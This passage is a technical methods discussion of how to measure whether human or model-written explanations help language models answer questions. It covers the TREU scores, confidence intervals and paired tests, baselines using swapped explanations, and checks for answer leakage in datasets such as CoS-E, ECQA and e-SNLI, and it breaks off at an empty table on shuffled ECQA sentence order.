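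At all ten sizes, the T5 model trained without explanations did worse when given CoS-E explanations at test time and better when given ECQA explanations. Training with explanations on a tenth of the CoS-E data is enough to remove the loss, so the loss may partly come from an unfamiliar input format. Yao and colleagues recommend including at least a small amount of training with explanations.

With 10% of the CoS-E data, the smallest size, the explanation-trained model did slightly better on bare questions than the no-explanation model (59.4% against 57.2%), but with 20% or more it did worse. Three runs are too few to tell whether the advantage at 10% is real.

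### Does TREU rank datasets more consistently?

The main argument for TREU over the test-only change is that TREU ranks the datasets the same way on both T5 and BART: ECQA first, then CoS-E v1.11, CoS-E v1.0, e-SNLI and ComVE. The test-only change gives this ranking on T5 but puts ComVE above e-SNLI on BART. Yao and colleagues conclude from this that TREU can rank explanation quality consistently, while the simulatability score "falls short".

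The evidence for this is thin. Five datasets make ten pairs, and the two models rank all ten pairs the same way under TREU and nine under the test-only change. They disagree only on e-SNLI and ComVE, whose test-only changes on BART are −0.230 and −0.216. If BART had scored 1.5 points lower on ComVE with explanations, the models would have agreed on that pair too.

On BART, TREU has an even smaller gap, 0.011, between the two versions of CoS-E (0.263 for v1.11 and 0.252 for v1.0). The train-and-test change alone would reverse their order, giving 0.257 for v1.11 and 0.278 for v1.0. So each part of TREU reverses one pair on BART, and in both cases the other part is just large enough to reverse it back.

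Whether gaps of 0.014 and 0.011 mean anything depends first on the number of test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the standard error of a difference between two independent accuracies is

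SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

BART's accuracy on the 1,000 ComVE test questions was 0.596 (standard error 0.016) with explanations and 0.812 (standard error 0.012) without. The test-only change of −0.216 therefore has a standard error of about 0.020. The corresponding change on e-SNLI, which has 9,824 test questions, has a standard error of about 0.006. The two changes differ by 0.014, with a standard error of about 0.021 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.05.

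This calculation overstates the standard error, because the two ComVE accuracies come from the same questions. Miller recommends comparing such results question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. Yao and colleagues don't publish results for individual questions, but the standard error would be smallest if explanations turned some of BART's right answers into wrong ones and never did the reverse. Even then, it would be about 0.014, as large as the gap itself, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

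The 0.011 difference between the CoS-E versions is less reliable, because TREU subtracts the no-explanation accuracy twice and the validation sets have only 1,221 and 950 questions. Its standard error is about 0.05 if all the accuracies are independent and about 0.02 in the best case. The data do not show which version of CoS-E has the higher TREU on BART.

These standard errors only cover the choice of test questions. Accuracy also varies between training runs that use the same model and data but different seeds. The table of results for the five datasets gives one accuracy for each condition and no spread across runs, but the experiment with different amounts of data gives some idea of what the spread might be. With all the ECQA training data, the three no-explanation models scored 56.2%, 57.2% and 56.5% on bare questions, and 70.1%, 64.1% and 71.1% when they received explanations. The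 test-only change depends on the accuracy with explanations, which varied by seven points between runs.

Training settings also affect the score. In the data-size experiment, Yao and colleagues used twice the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes in training) and half as many passes through the data as in the main experiment. With the full training data, TREU was 0.208 for CoS-E v1.0 and 0.540 for ECQA, compared with 0.133 and 0.591 in the main results. ECQA still scores far higher, but the score for CoS-E v1.0 shifted by 0.075, which is more than the 0.064 gap between the two CoS-E versions on T5.

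Other research on fine-tuning suggests that this kind of variation is common but differs a lot between tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a large dataset of question pairs and 12.83 points on COPA, a small dataset of two-option commonsense questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one training recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, although an estimate from only three runs is very uncertain. The spread invalidated five conclusions the team had already written down. They estimated they would need about 40 seeds per condition to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

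Even perfect agreement between T5 and BART would be weak evidence that a score measures explanation quality. Ranking the datasets by how many questions the no-explanation model gets wrong, without looking at any explanations, also gives the same order on both models: ECQA, CoS-E v1.11, CoS-E v1.0, ComVE, e-SNLI. TREU's ranking differs only in the order of the last two. A consistent ranking could therefore reflect how difficult the datasets are for this kind of model.

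The larger gaps in TREU are too big for noise from the test questions to plausibly reverse. ECQA scores at least 0.22 higher than every other dataset on both models, and both versions of CoS-E score at least 0.29 higher than e-SNLI and ComVE. The results support dividing the datasets into three groups (ECQA, the two versions of CoS-E, and e-SNLI with ComVE) better than they support ranking them from first to fifth.

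Even ECQA's lead applies only to explanations of the question the model has to answer. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put six worked examples into the prompts of four newer models, with or without human explanations of those examples, and gave no explanation of the test question. Average accuracy over five runs was 77.3% with explanations and 79.1% without on ECQA, and 72.6% with and 72.4% without on e-SNLI. The standard deviations with explanations were about three and four points respectively, so neither dataset's explanations made a clear difference when used in worked examples.

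### e-SNLI by label, and the negation conjecture

Because TREU consists of accuracies, researchers can compute it separately for each label. Yao and colleagues did this for e-SNLI to find out where the negative score came from.

| Correct label | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Neutral | −0.483 | −0.227 |
| Contradiction | 0.094 | −0.271 |

They report that both models trained without explanations lost more than 40 points on neutral examples when given explanations, and that BART also lost about 40 points on contradictions.

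These label scores don't quite fit the overall scores. The three labels are about equally common in the test set, so the average over labels should be close to TREU for the whole dataset. For T5, the average is −0.086 but the overall score is −0.157. For BART, the average is −0.161 and the overall score is −0.140. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The label scores are probably good enough to show that neutral examples are a problem for both models, but not for finer comparisons.

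Yao and colleagues suspect that the cause is negation, and that a model without practice misreads sentences that contain it. People tend to explain an entailment by pointing to what the two sentences share, as in "Ocean waves implies the beach." To explain why a hypothesis is neutral, they often give a counterexample or deny a generalisation. One worker, given a premise about a man posing in front of an advertisement and the hypothesis that it was for beer, wrote "Not all advertisements are ad for beer." To explain a contradiction, people often write that two things cannot both be true. ComVE, which has the lowest TREU, also has many explanations with negation, and its question asks which sentence is *against* common sense.

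ECQA explanations also contain negation, because they explain why the wrong options are wrong, but they still helped the models trained without explanations. Yao and colleagues argue that the negative words mostly concern the wrong options, so they don't count against the right one.

They present this as a hypothesis and leave a proper study to future work. Their own results give some reason to doubt it. If negation were the main obstacle, T5 should also have trouble with contradictions, but its score for them is positive. The difficulty also disappears with training, since the models trained with explanations got about 98% of e-SNLI right with the same explanations. The label and the style of explanation vary together, so it is impossible to separate their effects. A direct test would compare explanations with and without negation for the same examples.

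Later results with other models show that e-SNLI explanations can also raise accuracy. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, gave human explanations to two kinds of model on a balanced set of 840 e-SNLI examples. Their published differences imply that explanations raised average accuracy by about 29 points for four BERT-type models trained with them, and by about 15 points for GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, which were not fine-tuned on the task. T5 and BART, by contrast, had lost 23 points when first given e-SNLI explanations.

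The comparison isn't exact, because T5 and BART had been fine-tuned to answer without explanations, while the prompt for the three larger models included an instruction to use the explanation provided. Either difference could account for the better result. The larger models also didn't benefit from human explanations on every dataset. On HealthFC, a dataset of 750 health claims with medical evidence, their average accuracy fell by about nine points, while the BERT-type models gained about three.

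Based on the negation hypothesis, Yao and colleagues advise annotators to avoid counterexamples and to describe the relation between concepts in precise words. This advice would be doubtful for explanations meant for people, because a neutral label means that the premise leaves the hypothesis open, and a counterexample is a natural way to show that. For the hypothesis that a woman with a big grin is young, one worker wrote that she "could've been old rather than young", which is why the label is neutral. Rewriting such explanations might raise their TREU scores on T5 and BART without making them clearer to people. Yao and colleagues themselves caution that a higher score need not mean higher quality to people.

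## Choosing what to compare against

The measured gain from explanations depends on the baseline researchers choose. In their 2026 study of explanations in prompts, Dhaini and colleagues gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B true-or-false puzzles such as "not not ( True and False )". The model got 98.1% right after seeing six worked examples with explanations written by another model, GPT-4o mini. It got 61.9% after worked examples without explanations, so the explanations appear to have added 36 points. But when the researchers gave it no examples or explanations and just told it to think step by step, it got 98.9%, almost a point higher than with the explained examples.

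### The question alone

For fine-tuned models, the basic comparison is EE − NN, the train-and-test change. This difference includes everything the explanations contribute, which covers useful knowledge but also leaked answers and any effect of simply having more text in the input.

This baseline is easier to get wrong with prompted models. In the 2026 study, the prompts with explained examples also told the model to write its own explanation, while the baseline examples had only questions and answers. The 36-point gain on the logic puzzles therefore reflects both the explanations in the prompt and the chance to work through the puzzle in writing. The step-by-step baseline allows written reasoning but has no examples, so it isn't an exact match either. A fairer baseline would keep the six examples, leave out their explanations, and still tell the model to reason before it answers.

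### A model that has never seen explanations

Researchers can also give explanations to the no-explanation model at test time and compute the test-only change, NE − NN. This needs no further training. A gain is fairly easy to interpret, but a loss could mean that the explanations are bad, or only that the model was never trained on inputs with text after the answer options.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, analyse the same difficulty for highlighted words. To test whether a highlight marks the words that matter, researchers often delete all the other words and see how the model's confidence changes. Earlier critics had pointed out that a drop might come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Hase and colleagues add that a model's output on such inputs depends partly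 on chance factors such as its random starting weights. For example, a model trained to rate single words as positive or negative will still give a rating when the word is replaced with a mask symbol that never appeared in training, but it can't have learned that rating from the data.

A T5 model that suddenly receives a sentence beginning with "because" is in a milder version of this situation, since it was pretrained on English text. This may be why the ECQA models of Yao and colleagues agreed closely when they received only the questions, but not when they also received explanations.

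As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on both kinds of input. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label and most of the words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models performed much better on the reduced inputs. The equivalent for free-text explanations would be to train one model on every question twice, once alone and once with its explanation, and compare its accuracy on the two forms. Yao and colleagues did not train a model like this.

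### Explanations from the wrong example

A cheaper way to separate content from format is to shuffle the explanations, so that each question comes with an explanation of some other question. The input then has the usual form and about the usual length, but the text doesn't fit. With NS for the no-explanation model's accuracy on swapped explanations,

NE − NN = (NE − NS) + (NS − NN).

The first part is the benefit of an explanation that belongs to the question. The second is the effect, usually negative, of adding one that doesn't. Format accounts for only part of this harm, because a swapped explanation can also mislead the model by arguing for a different answer.

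This would help explain why T5 lost 23 points on e-SNLI when it first received explanations. If swapped explanations caused a much larger loss, the content of the right ones must have been helping, and the format would be the likely cause of the original loss. If the loss were the same, T5 would have been getting nothing from the content. Yao and colleagues did not run this condition.

If a model is trained with explanations, they should be swapped in training as well as at test time. A model that has learned to rely on matching explanations will give wrong answers when they are swapped only at test time, and the drop in accuracy confirms only that it relies on them. When e-SNLI explanations are swapped at random, about a third come from an example with the same label and may contain that label's typical wording, such as "not all" for neutral. Swapping only between examples with different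 labels removes this clue, and swapping only between examples with the same label shows how much it helps.

In 2025, Dhaini and colleagues tested randomly chosen explanations on e-SNLI and HealthFC and found that these worked less well than the real ones, but did not give figures. The 2026 study gives figures for explanations in worked examples. The researchers kept the six questions and answers fixed and shuffled only the explanations, and they also ran the same examples with no explanations. The table shows average accuracy over four models (GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) for human explanations. The middle row is calculated from the differences that Dhaini and colleagues report.

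| Human explanations in the six worked examples | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Swapped | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| Matching | 77.4% | 76.2% |

On e-SNLI, matching explanations improved accuracy by only 2.5 points over no explanations. The formula splits this into a 10.6-point gain from matching content and an 8.1-point loss from including mismatched explanations. Comparing only with the bare examples would have missed how much the content mattered. On ECQA, matching and mismatched explanations were equally accurate, and both were about three points worse than none. The ECQA figure is uncertain, though, because Mistral's accuracy with matching explanations had a standard deviation of 20.7 points over five runs, which pulls down the average for that row.

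Dhaini and colleagues also tested explanations taken from a different dataset, using only model-written ones. Pairing ECQA examples with e-SNLI explanations by GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with matching explanations, and the reverse lowered it by 11.3 points. Shuffling GPT-4o mini's explanations within each dataset lowered accuracy more, by 12.4 points on ECQA and 16.2 on e-SNLI. Perhaps a model can ignore text that is plainly off topic more easily than text that argues for a wrong answer in the right style. Explanations from another dataset also differ in length, vocabulary and purpose (GPT-4o mini wrote 39 words per explanation for ECQA and 23 for e-SNLI), so it is hard to say what the comparison isolates.

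### Human and model-written explanations

Someone deciding whether to pay annotators also needs to compare human explanations with ones that a language model writes at almost no cost. In 2025, Dhaini and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every example in the two datasets and had each model write an explanation for it. They then tested these explanations on the same four fine-tuned and three prompted models as the human ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanations. The human row was calculated by subtraction from the paper's results, and the other rows are for models that wrote explanations without seeing any human examples.

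| Who wrote the explanations | e-SNLI, fine-tuned | e-SNLI, prompted | HealthFC, fine-tuned | HealthFC, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +29.0 | +15.5 | +2.7 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +19.4 | −7.1 | +4.6 | −7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | +8.7 | −15.5 | +3.9 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3 | +11.3 | −10.0 | +6.0 | +5.2 |
| Mixtral | +11.9 | −12.5 | +5.6 | −3.7 |

On e-SNLI, human explanations were far better than any model's and were the only ones that helped the prompted models. But the comparison is unfair, because the researchers told the explainer models not to reveal or hint at the label, while the human writers had no such instruction. A human explanation that gives the label away will score higher than a model-written one that avoids it, whichever is the better explanation. A fair comparison would need to give both kinds of writer the same instructions.

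On HealthFC the order reversed, with model-written explanations ahead of human ones. For the fine-tuned models, the advantage was only one to four points, with standard deviations of about four to six. Among the prompted models, human explanations lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 by around ten points and slightly raised those of Llama 3.3. Dhaini and colleagues point out that the two datasets' explanations have different purposes. Those in e-SNLI give the logical step from premise to label, while those in HealthFC summarise medical evidence.

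The summaries can also be cautious. For a question on whether masks reduce coronavirus infections, the correct label is that the evidence supports the claim. The human explanation says that studies suggest they do, but that nobody can quantify the protection precisely and it probably depends on the type of mask. This might reasonably lead a model to answer "not enough information". That is only a guess at why accuracy fell, but counting which wrong labels the models chose would be an easy way to check.

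Model-written explanations can also differ greatly depending on how the model is prompted. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on prompts containing eight worked examples, with explanations written by people or by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote one set of explanations after seeing a human-explained example of each label, and another set without seeing any. On SNLI, Llama 2 scored 69.3% without explanations, 73.0% with human ones, 74.2% with the ChatGPT explanations written after seeing examples, and 55.4% with those written without them. ChatGPT's explanations could therefore look better or much worse than human ones, depending on whether its prompt included three examples.

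The choice of test questions changed the result too. Human explanations raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI questions for all five models, by 0.2 to 6.1 points. But they lowered accuracy for four of the five, by up to 6.7 points, on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues such as shared words. Explanations from the guided ChatGPT raised accuracy on HANS for all five.

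### Six benchmarks and four sources

In a broader 2026 study, Dhaini and colleagues tested four models. For each model, they picked worked examples from questions it had got wrong without any examples. They added explanations written by people, the model itself, or one of two outside models (GPT-4o mini and o3-mini). The benchmarks were ECQA and e-SNLI, which have human explanations, and four that don't: SNARKS (which of two sentences is sarcastic), the logic puzzles, a set of questions about what caused an event in a short story, and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

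| Benchmark | Examples only | Step by step, no examples | Human | Self-written | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 59.1 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 58.7 | 75.2 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 67.1 | 80.6 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 64.8 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
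| GSM8K | 72.4 | 80.9 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

The large gains are on SNARKS and the logic puzzles, where the step-by-step baseline also far exceeds the examples-only baseline. On GSM8K, explanations by outside models added about four points to the examples-only score but fell about four points short of the step-by-step score. On the two benchmarks with human explanations, explanations showed little sign of a benefit, whether humans or models wrote them.

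Human explanations helped some models and hurt others, which the averages don't show. On e-SNLI, the explanations raised Llama-3.3-70B from 73.5% to 80.7% and lowered Mistral from 67.9% to 60.9%. On ECQA, Mistral lost 5.6 points, GPT-4o mini and the larger Llama lost one or two, and the smaller Llama gained 1.4. A study using only one of these models could have reported either a clear benefit or a clear harm from the same e-SNLI explanations, depending on the model.

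Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether faithful explanations make better examples. For this test they used explanations that each model wrote itself, since a faithfulness score needs a model whose behaviour the text is supposed to describe. They used two automatic scores. The first averages three checks: whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered from it, whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another option, and whether the model detects that information is missing after the keywords it chose are removed. For the second, the model edits its explanation to support a different answer, and the original counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. The two scores disagreed on about half of the explanations, which is roughly the rate expected by chance.

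Choosing the examples with the most faithful self-written explanations, rather than choosing at random, raised average accuracy over the six benchmarks by 1.0 point with one faithfulness score and 0.9 with the other. But choosing different explanations also changes the questions. When the researchers removed the explanations, accuracy was still 2.7 and 2.5 points higher with the selected examples than with random ones. Compared with the same examples without explanations, the explanations added 2.0 points for random examples and less than half a point for those selected for faithfulness. The small overall gain therefore probably came from the choice of questions.

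The results for human explanations fit this reading. Accuracy with human explanations rose slightly on ECQA and e-SNLI under all four selection rules, including the two that picked the least faithful self-written explanations. The faithfulness scores rated the self-written explanations rather than the human ones, so the increase can only come from which questions were selected.

Picking the least faithful self-written explanations lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points with the first score and 4.1 with the second, but both averages depend heavily on a few extreme results. With the first score, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78.0% to 23.0% on ECQA, close to guessing, which accounts for about two-thirds of the average loss. With the second, the whole loss came from GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the least faithful explanations gave accuracy 2.8 points higher than randomly chosen ones, and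 also higher than the most faithful ones.

Another reason not to call these explanations faithful is that some of them justify an answer the model had not given. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers gave it the correct label and had it write a new explanation, which can't describe how the model reached its original answer.

### A minimum set of conditions

A study of human explanations needs at least four conditions, all on the same test questions.

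| Condition | What it shows when subtracted from accuracy with the real explanation |
|---|---|
| Question alone | The total benefit |
| Explanation swapped from another question in the dataset | The benefit of content that fits the question |
| Vacuous explanation that only restates the answer | The benefit beyond naming the answer |
| The real explanation | – |

Measuring a gain requires a baseline in which the model sees only the question, but this baseline can't show where the gain comes from. Giving the model an explanation written for a different question tests whether any extra text would have helped as much. This swap can't isolate the effect of a leaked answer, because it removes the answer and the useful content together. That requires a vacuous explanation, which gives away the answer but adds no useful content.

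For fine-tuned models, each condition needs its own training runs. Four conditions with five seeds each make 20 runs, which is practical for a model the size of T5-base. For prompted models, the instructions and worked examples have to be the same in every condition. Testing a model trained without explanations by giving it explanations at test time is worth adding when someone plans to use explanations with an existing model. Model-written explanations are worth adding when they are a real alternative to paying people to write them. Explanations from another dataset are optional.

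### How much room there was to improve

Even a well-chosen baseline limits the gain. T5 already got 90.7% of e-SNLI questions right without explanations, so the best possible explanations could have added only 9.3 points. On ECQA they could have added 42.8. One way to adjust for this headroom is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

share of headroom = (EE − NN) / (1 − NN).

This is also the share of the no-explanation model's errors that disappear. Yao and colleagues do not report it, so the figures in the table are new calculations from their accuracies. Gains and headroom are in percentage points.

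| Dataset | T5 gain | T5 headroom | T5 share | BART gain | BART headroom | BART share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 41.7 | 42.8 | 97% | 47.3 | 57.2 | 83% |
| e-SNLI | 7.4 | 9.3 | 80% | 9.0 | 11.2 | 80% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 18.3 | 30.5 | 60% | 27.8 | 48.8 | 57% |
| ComVE | 6.9 | 12.0 | 58% | 5.2 | 18.8 | 28% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 19.5 | 39.2 | 50% | 25.7 | 55.7 | 46% |

ECQA ranks first by both raw gain and share of headroom, but the rest of the order changes. By raw gain on T5, CoS-E v1.11 is second and e-SNLI is fourth, with less than half the gain of CoS-E v1.11. TREU, which combines raw changes, also puts e-SNLI below both versions of CoS-E. By share of headroom, e-SNLI is second and CoS-E v1.11 is last. Neither order is the correct one, because a gain of 19.5 points means the model answers 19.5 more questions in every hundred correctly, while a share of 80% means it makes 80% fewer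 mistakes. Since the ranking depends on which measure is used, scores from different tasks do not by themselves rank the quality of explanations.

The share has the practical advantage of depending less on the amount of training data. In the data-size experiment by Yao and colleagues, the raw gain on CoS-E v1.0 was 30 points with a tenth of the training data and 22 points with all of it, while the share was 70% both times. On ECQA, the raw gain fell from 50 to 42 points, while the share went from 96% to 97%. The share still depends on training settings, since it was 60% for CoS-E v1.0 in the main experiment.

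The share also becomes unreliable when headroom is small. ComVE's 58% on T5 has a standard error of about seven points if the two accuracies are independent, which is too large to rank ComVE above or below either version of CoS-E. 100% accuracy may be the wrong ceiling too, because some recorded labels may be wrong. A good model should miss those questions, but an explanation written to defend a wrong label can lead the model to give a wrong answer that is scored as correct.

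Chance accuracy also limits how much a model can lose. When T5 received explanations only at test time, its accuracy on ComVE fell by 35.3 of the 38 points that separated it from chance. On e-SNLI it fell by 23.1 of about 57 points. The drop on ComVE was larger in raw points, and the difference between the two datasets is even greater when each drop is measured as a share of the possible loss.

### Repeated runs and paired tests

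Prompted models also vary from run to run. Over five runs in the 2026 study, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on ECQA had a standard deviation of 0.8 points with examples only and 12.2 points when the examples included human explanations. Its average fell from 83.2% to 81.2%, a difference too small to interpret given that much variation. Adding explanations also raised Mistral's standard deviation on e-SNLI from 1.7 to 12.6 points. Explanations made accuracy unstable for some of these prompts, which averages alone don't show.

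Repeated runs are not enough, however, because they usually reuse the same test questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. If A is a model's score on a question x and ε stands for the randomness in its answer,

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The first term is data noise, which comes from having this set of questions and not another equally good one. The second is prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the model with 52 is not reliably better, because the number of right answers would typically shift by about five with a new set of questions.

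The question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends can make the result much more precise. Suppose that, out of n questions, a model gets b right only with explanations and c right only without them. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In a paired comparison, questions that the model gets right in both conditions, or wrong in both, matter only because they count toward the total number of questions. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 80% to 83%. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With a paired comparison, if explanations fixed 50 answers and spoiled 20, the standard error is 0.8 points and the gain is clear. If they fixed 130 and spoiled 100, it is 1.5 points and the gain is borderline. Both cases produce the same accuracies, so readers can't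 distinguish them if a paper reports only accuracies.

For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. For paired comparisons with one answer per question, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is a model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. The 2026 study by Dhaini and colleagues used only 168 e-SNLI examples. At 72% accuracy, the rule gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so a single run for one model couldn't reliably detect a change of less than about 7 points.

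These calculations suit prompted models, which can answer the same question many times. A fine-tuned T5 usually gives one fixed answer to each question, and its randomness comes from training. A bad seed can affect hundreds of questions at once, so averaging over questions does not remove its effect. Researchers have to retrain the model with several seeds in each condition and keep the answers to every question from every run.

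In their significance tests, He and colleagues ran each condition four times and compared the averages with a t-test, which accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of test questions. They marked results with a p-value below 0.1 and made 150 comparisons with the no-explanation baseline (five models, ten test sets and three kinds of explanation). If explanations had no effect, about 15 of these comparisons would pass that threshold by chance.

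Dhaini and colleagues used a paired test, the Stuart–Maxwell test, for explanations that models wrote themselves, but the significance levels do not follow the differences in accuracy. On ECQA, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% without explanations and 82.8% with them, and they report this as significant at the 1% level. A rise from 61.9% to 93.5% on the logic puzzles is significant only at the 10% level. The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether two sets of paired answers are spread over the categories in the same way, so it probably detected a change in which options the models chose, such as picking the first option more often. A test of whether accuracy changed should use the counts b and c.

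### Benchmarks that are too easy or too familiar

Some benchmarks leave almost no room for improvement. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B scored 98.9% on the logic puzzles, missing fewer than three of the 250, so no explanation could measurably improve on that baseline. The four models in the 2026 study are also well behind current ones, which should have even less room to improve on tests of this kind.

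If a model's answers vary between runs, testing explanations only on questions the model got wrong without them creates a false gain. The model would get some of those questions right on a second attempt without any help. Researchers who select hard questions this way should therefore measure the baseline again with a separate set of runs.

A model can also score well without explanations because it has memorized the test data. SNLI, e-SNLI and ECQA have been public for years, and He and colleagues note that models such as ChatGPT may have trained on datasets that include explanations. If so, a model tested in the "no explanation" condition may already have seen the question, the answer and the human explanation together. This would tend to raise the baseline and make the explanations look less useful than they are. It would also make the distinction between human and model-written explanations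 less clear, since a model could reproduce parts of a human text it has seen.

Older evaluation models have the advantage that they can predate the explanations being tested. T5 and BART date from 2019 and ECQA from 2021, so neither model can have seen the ECQA explanations in pretraining, though the underlying questions may already have been online. For current models, the safest test uses new questions that the model often gets wrong without help, paired with newly written explanations.

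## Checking whether the explanation gives away the answer

One question in CommonsenseQA asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The options are mildred's coffee shop, mexico, diner, kitchen and canteen, and the CoS-E explanation is "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." The fact is relevant, but a model can pick the right option without reading the question, because the explanation names only one of the five in full. Another question asks where a cheap book will be found. Its explanation, "discount shop retail shop", contains no fact, but it points just as clearly to the right option, discount store.

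An explanation can also leak a label without naming it. One person explained a neutral e-SNLI example with "You can not infer they are at church", which would make little sense for an entailment or a contradiction. Other explanations fit more than one label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

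### Predicting the answer from the explanation alone

The basic check for leakage is to train a model to predict the label from the explanation without the question (but with the answer options, if these change from question to question), then compare its accuracy with guessing. On e-SNLI, where guessing gets about 33%, a model that Camburu and colleagues trained this way reached 96.83%. This was higher than the 84.01% reached by a network of the same kind that read the premise and hypothesis without any explanation.

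In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues applied the check to each explanation separately, counting it as leaking if a T5 model got the answer right from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E v1.0 and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

These figures include lucky guesses. Both tasks have three options, so a model that learned nothing from the explanation would still be right a third of the time. If T5 either infers the answer from the explanation or guesses at random, about 78% of CoS-E explanations and 96% of e-SNLI explanations give away the answer.

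T5 also misses some leaks. Hase and colleagues tried to guess the answer themselves from 600 explanations, some by people and some by one of their models. They succeeded in 87 cases where T5 failed, and failed in 45 where T5 succeeded. (The CoS-E version of T5 had no practice with explanations alone during training, which may have lowered its accuracy.)

Sun and colleagues checked CoS-E v1.11 by hand and found that 629 of its 1,221 validation explanations (52%) give away the answer. This is probably lower than 85% because version 1.11 has more useless explanations and five options instead of three, and because a person looking for a stated answer will overlook subtler clues that a model can use.

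Leaks may be so common partly because the people who wrote these explanations had already seen the correct label. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models, which tended to state the answer early and then argue towards it when they could see it. Models trained on such reasoning also did this more often. In one comparison, 48.7% of their solutions to mathematics problems had the correct answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, against 36.5% for models trained on reasoning written without the answer. The experiment didn't test whether people write differently when they don't know the answer.

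### Which CoS-E explanations helped the model

A leak means that a model could take a shortcut, not that it does. To see how much of the task benefit comes from leaks, Sun and colleagues sorted the CoS-E explanations by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge. The coffee explanation does both. They judged that an explanation about a basketball with a hole, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", adds knowledge without leaking the answer. "This word is most relevant" does neither.

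They then fine-tuned T5-base on all the training questions, attaching explanations to between 5% and 100% of them, and tested it on each group. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for training with 5% of the explanations are averages over three random selections.

| Type of explanation | Questions | No-explanation model, shown explanations | Trained with 5% of explanations | Trained with all explanations |
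|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.68 | 59.89 | 71.19 |
| Knowledge and leak | 82 | 46.34 | 87.40 | 97.56 |
| Leak, no knowledge | 547 | 46.80 | 89.03 | 96.34 |
| Neither | 533 | 45.97 | 54.72 | 57.97 |
| All | 1,221 | 46.11 | 72.53 | 78.46 |

When an explanation leaks the answer, background knowledge makes almost no difference. The fully trained model got 97.56% right with it and 96.34% without it. When explanations had neither a leak nor background knowledge, the model scored 57.97%, close to the 57.00% that the no-explanation model scored on the questions alone.

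Sun and colleagues give that 57.00% only for the whole validation set, so we have to estimate the gain for each group. If the no-explanation model was equally accurate in all four groups, training with all the explanations added about 262 right answers, about 248 of them on questions with leaking explanations. On that assumption, roughly 95% of the task benefit of CoS-E came from explanations that give the answer away.

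The explanations in the group with knowledge and no leak could help only by informing the model, and the group's accuracy of 71.19% suggests that they did. But the group has only 59 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 83%. It is also unclear exactly which questions belong in the group. The right option for the basketball question is "full of air", and "air" is the only content word that the explanation shares with any option, so the explanation may partly give away the answer.

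### Sentence order in ECQA

ECQA explanations discuss every option, so naming the correct one shouldn't be enough to give it away. But Sun and colleagues noticed that the explanations all discuss the correct option before the wrong ones, so a model can learn to pick whichever option comes first. To test whether models do this, the team shuffled the sentences of each explanation during training, at test time, or both.

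| Explanations in training | Accuracy, original order at test | Accuracy, shuffled at test |
|---|---|---|
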